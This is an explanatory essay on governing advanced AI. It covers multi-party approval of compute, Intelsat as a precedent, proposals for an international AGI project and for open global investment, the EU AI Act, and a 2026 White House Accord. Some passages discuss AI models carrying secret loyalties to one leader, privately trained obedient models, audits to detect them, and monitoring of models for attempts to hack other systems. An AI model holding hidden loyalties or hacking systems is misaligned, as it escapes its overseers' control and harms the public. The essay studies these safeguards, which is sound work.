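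Refusing a request can also be an abuse. An official who wants to deny compute to a hostile newspaper or a rival company needs only one friendly approver if approval must be unanimous, but three under the three-vote rule. A stricter rule therefore makes compute harder to misuse but easier to withhold. Sastry and colleagues warn that multi-party control could give enormous power to everyone who holds a veto. For example, from 1652 any member of the Polish-Lithuanian parliament could end its session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign governments bribed members to do so, and by 1795 the country's neighbours had divided up all its territory. A law could reduce this danger by requiring many approvals only for the few largest runs and allowing other requests unless a majority objected.

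The approvers would also need to know what they were approving, but developers would want to keep the details secret. Sastry and colleagues suggest research on zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove a claim without revealing anything else. Such a proof might show how much compute a run would use, but it would be unlikely to show what the developer intended to do with the model.

A government with the chips on its own soil might eventually break the locks or make new chips without them. The locks would still slow it down, and the other approvers might notice what it was doing.

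### How Intelsat was governed

Governments have shared control of a valuable technology through weighted votes before. In August 1964, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat, a consortium to own and run a global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how it worked. Members put in capital, paid for the service they used and shared the returns. Their votes depended on their estimated use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1% of the vote. A cap on new members' votes guaranteed it at least 50.5%, so nothing could pass without US support.

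But the United States could not make every decision alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5% of the votes on top of its own. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, the additional share required fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch but not block it indefinitely, and the United States still needed allies. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

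An American company, COMSAT, managed the system. Congress had provided for the company in a 1962 law, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. Other companies competed for contracts to develop the satellites.

Intelsat's founders meant these arrangements to be temporary. The United States got favourable terms quickly by promising to negotiate permanent terms later, and it kept the promise. The permanent terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competition from other satellites and undersea cables had made it less important.

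This is an encouraging case of a dominant country giving up control on schedule. But all sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and communications satellites could not be used in place of an army. A country whose lead in AI kept growing would have much less reason to honour such a promise. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to make this trade for AI, and leaves open whether anyone could enforce an agreement against a member with a decisive advantage.

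### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the Intelsat model into a detailed plan for a project with nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen for their importance to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is even more important to that supply chain, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Companies and other countries could buy shares.

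The United States would have 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would have 15% between them. Countries that obeyed the project's rules would get 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies would get no votes. The United States could therefore make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what rules to train it to follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

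Major decisions would need the support of six of the nine other founders, so any four could block one. This is probably the most useful protection in the plan, but the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Companies' shares would carry no votes, so if companies bought all of the remaining 23%, the United States would hold 52/77, or 67.5%, of the voting shares. If the project counted only voting shares, the United States could amend the treaty on its own. Forethought calls the plan work in progress, so this may be an oversight, but the other founders would want to correct it before signing.

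The plan also has physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the project. Half the data centres would be outside the country, and leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches. It suggests instead that each founding member own some of the chips and be able to destroy the chips it owns.

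The project would also encrypt its models and split the decryption key, possibly using Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key is a number, the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Two people who each know one point on the line can draw it and find the key, but one point alone reveals nothing, because lines through it cross the axis at every height. A curve of degree five needs six points instead of two, so each of the nine founders could hold one point, and any six could recover the key.

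Encryption protects a stored model much better than one in use. Chips normally have to decrypt a model's parameters to run it, and a government that controlled the building might copy the parameters at that moment. The other founders would have to rely on the security of the chips, on inspectors, or on noticing the theft in time to use the kill switches.

Like the first Intelsat agreement, the treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Five years would be a very long time if AGI soon led to superintelligence. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that the first project to build AGI might give power back to others, for instance by releasing its models or handing them to political leaders, but the project itself would decide whether to do so. The American promise to renegotiate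 is therefore most credible if AI advances slowly, which is also when the project would be least dangerous.

Countries that did not join would still get a fraction of the profits, access to some models and the right to trade in AI products, as long as they trained no model above 10^27 FLOP without permission and did not attack members. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people within its borders. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

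These benefits give outsiders a reason to cooperate but hardly any control. Half of the outsiders' 10% would be divided equally among countries and the other half by population. If every country qualified, India, with nearly 18% of the world's people, would get about 0.9%. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the project's board. The draft treaty also names no court where outsiders could sue if members broke their promises.

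Forethought's author became more hesitant about the plan after first writing it, partly because AI might improve itself less dramatically than the author had expected, and because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make companies solve alignment.

### Shares for anyone who can buy them

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AI development with companies and letting people all over the world own them. He describes a publicly traded company based in the United States, with perhaps a 20% limit on the share that any one foreign country could hold. The US government would still regulate the company and could stop it from developing more advanced models. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares.

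This design mainly protects against seizure by a government. Courts would enforce it through ordinary property law, which Bostrom trusts more than a new institution created for the purpose. Powerful investors in many countries would lose money if the government took the company, so they would have reason to defend it. The company could also put data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its word.

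Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American government project. He compares the two by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so if they shared a national project equally and nobody else got anything, the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042). Bostrom estimates that the world's shareholdings are slightly less unequal, with a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92.

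Spreading share ownership widely does not necessarily spread control, because some shares can carry more votes than others. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1% of all shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held the lowest class, the founders would have 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91%. Bostrom says that the numbers are only illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be widely distributed too. But founders of technology companies often insist on extra votes, and poor people would have very few shares of any class.

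The government's promises might not last either. In 2024 Congress passed a law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban on the app, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025. Congress could pass a similar law about foreign owners of an AI company.

Open Global Investment offers less protection against a chief executive whose AI obeys him alone. Shareholders could vote to dismiss him, but they would need someone to make him leave. Bostrom relies on government regulation to do this, so the government must be strong enough to stop the company but also willing to leave it alone. He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. In his single-company version, governments might help the company by restricting competitors' access to chips, which would bring back much of the danger of a monopoly.

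### Safeguards inside a project

Some safeguards could work under any kind of ownership. A project could publish the rules it trains its AI to follow, so that outsiders could object to bad rules and notice when a model broke them. Forethought would use the founders' votes on major decisions to keep the AI from being loyal to any one person or country. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that tells them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

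Published rules for AI behaviour guard only against misuse of the models that follow them. Anthropic's constitution, for example, covers its general-access models but not all of its specialised ones. A leader who wanted an obedient system could leave the published rules unchanged and train a separate model in private.

Audits could look for such models and for secret loyalties. The experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues suggested that auditors would have to examine the model and its training data, not just question the model. Someone could add a loyalty after the audit, so auditors would also need to record a hash of the model they examined and check it against the model in use. A project's leaders could still dismiss the auditors, but they would find it harder to hide the dismissal if the auditors had to report regularly to several outside institutions.

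Shared access would keep a small group from being the only people with the best AI. A project might have to give courts, legislators and opposition parties the same models as the executive, along with enough compute to run them. If these institutions used the project's own data centres, its leaders could slow or cut off their access. Chips that a court or legislature controlled in a separate building would be much harder to take away. Some capabilities, such as designing biological weapons, would be too dangerous to share this widely.

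Whistleblowers could expose what auditors missed. Since January 2026, California has barred the largest AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report catastrophic dangers. Employees of a secret federal project would probably have to complain to an inspector general instead. In 2019 the inspector general Michael Atkinson told Congress that an intelligence official had filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The House impeached Trump, the Senate acquitted him, and in April 2020 he dismissed Atkinson. Whistleblowing would also become rarer as AI replaced the employees who might notice misconduct.

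### Measures that leave compute in many hands

Governments can also supervise AI companies without taking their chips. None of the measures in the table creates a body that allocates compute, so they leave much less power for anyone to abuse.

| Measure | Legally binding? | Who enforces it | How it could stop working |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose AI models | Yes | European Commission | EU legislators weaken the rules, or a developer leaves the EU market |
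| Illinois's audit law | Yes, for the companies it covers | Illinois authorities | Congress overrides state law |
| Embedded evaluators | No | The companies that admit them | A company withdraws their access |
| White House Accord | No | Company boards and the auditors that companies hire | A company stops complying |

The European Union has the strongest of these powers. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

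These rules apply to models that developers put on the EU market, so a company that kept its best model for its own research might escape them. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act could stop a careless release in Europe, but it would do little to keep an American president from using a secret model against his opponents.

Illinois's audit law provides a binding outside check. But states generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations without permission from Congress, so if the federal government merged the companies into a national project, Illinois might no longer be able to demand the audit it could require of a private developer.

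Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026, could see much more than an auditor who visits once a year. But people who work inside a company every day, or their employers, can become reluctant to criticise it. In 2012, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had placed inside the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She said her managers had pressed her to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts threw out her lawsuit. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority to work inside a bank, AI evaluators depend on the company's invitation.

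### The White House Accord

The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. In May 2026, Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for an executive order on frontier models because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. He later signed a version that described the arrangement as voluntary collaboration, according to Fortune (2026).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed on 29 September. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of checks. Each company would monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team would make sure the monitoring worked, an outside auditor would assess it, and a committee of independent directors would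 receive the reports and see that the company fixed any problems.

The companies met administration officials on 3 December and set dates for some of this, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committees meet to review compliance.

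Trump called the Accord morally binding, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz, but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single method of testing. The companies will develop standards together. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text as allowing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

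The four layers closely resemble the checks large companies use on their accounts. The energy company Enron had an outside auditor and an audit committee, but still hid enormous debts before it collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for Enron, so it stood to lose a lot of money by offending its client. In response, Congress required executives to certify their companies' accounts under threat of prison and set up a board to inspect auditors. The Accord includes similar committees and auditors but not the penalties or inspections.

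The Accord also focuses mainly on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems, rather than on the dangers of concentrated power. An auditor could confirm that the controls worked as the company intended without asking whether the company's intentions were good. The Accord calls for companies to monitor alignment, which could include checking for secret loyalties, but the text does not mention such checks. It also places no limits on how the government may use AI.

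### What supporters of stronger control would still want

Audits and evaluators would not satisfy people who think nobody should build superintelligence yet. A company could meet every deadline in the Accord and still continue to build superintelligence. The EU could withdraw a dangerous model from sale, but by then the developer would already have trained it, and someone might have stolen a copy. MIRI's draft treaty would instead stop the training run and cover governments as well as companies.

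These measures also don't cover every developer. No Chinese company signed the Accord, and an auditor in California can't find an undeclared cluster in another country. A worldwide system of chip registries and inspections might find one, though small sites would be hard to detect. People who fear that one reckless project could kill everyone will therefore worry more about these gaps than about the risk of giving a world body too much power.

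Senator Sanders's supporters object that even perfect audits would leave the profits and most of the decisions with the current owners. A tax and competition rules could address some of this without putting the chips under one authority, but they would not give the public a vote on how fast AI should advance.

Governments could fill some of these gaps by adding a legal limit on the largest training runs, with independent inspectors and a right of appeal. This would leave the chips with many owners and give the regulator no say over ordinary uses of AI. A worldwide limit would still require agreement with China. The regulator would also have to lower the limit as algorithms improved, and each reduction would affect more people.
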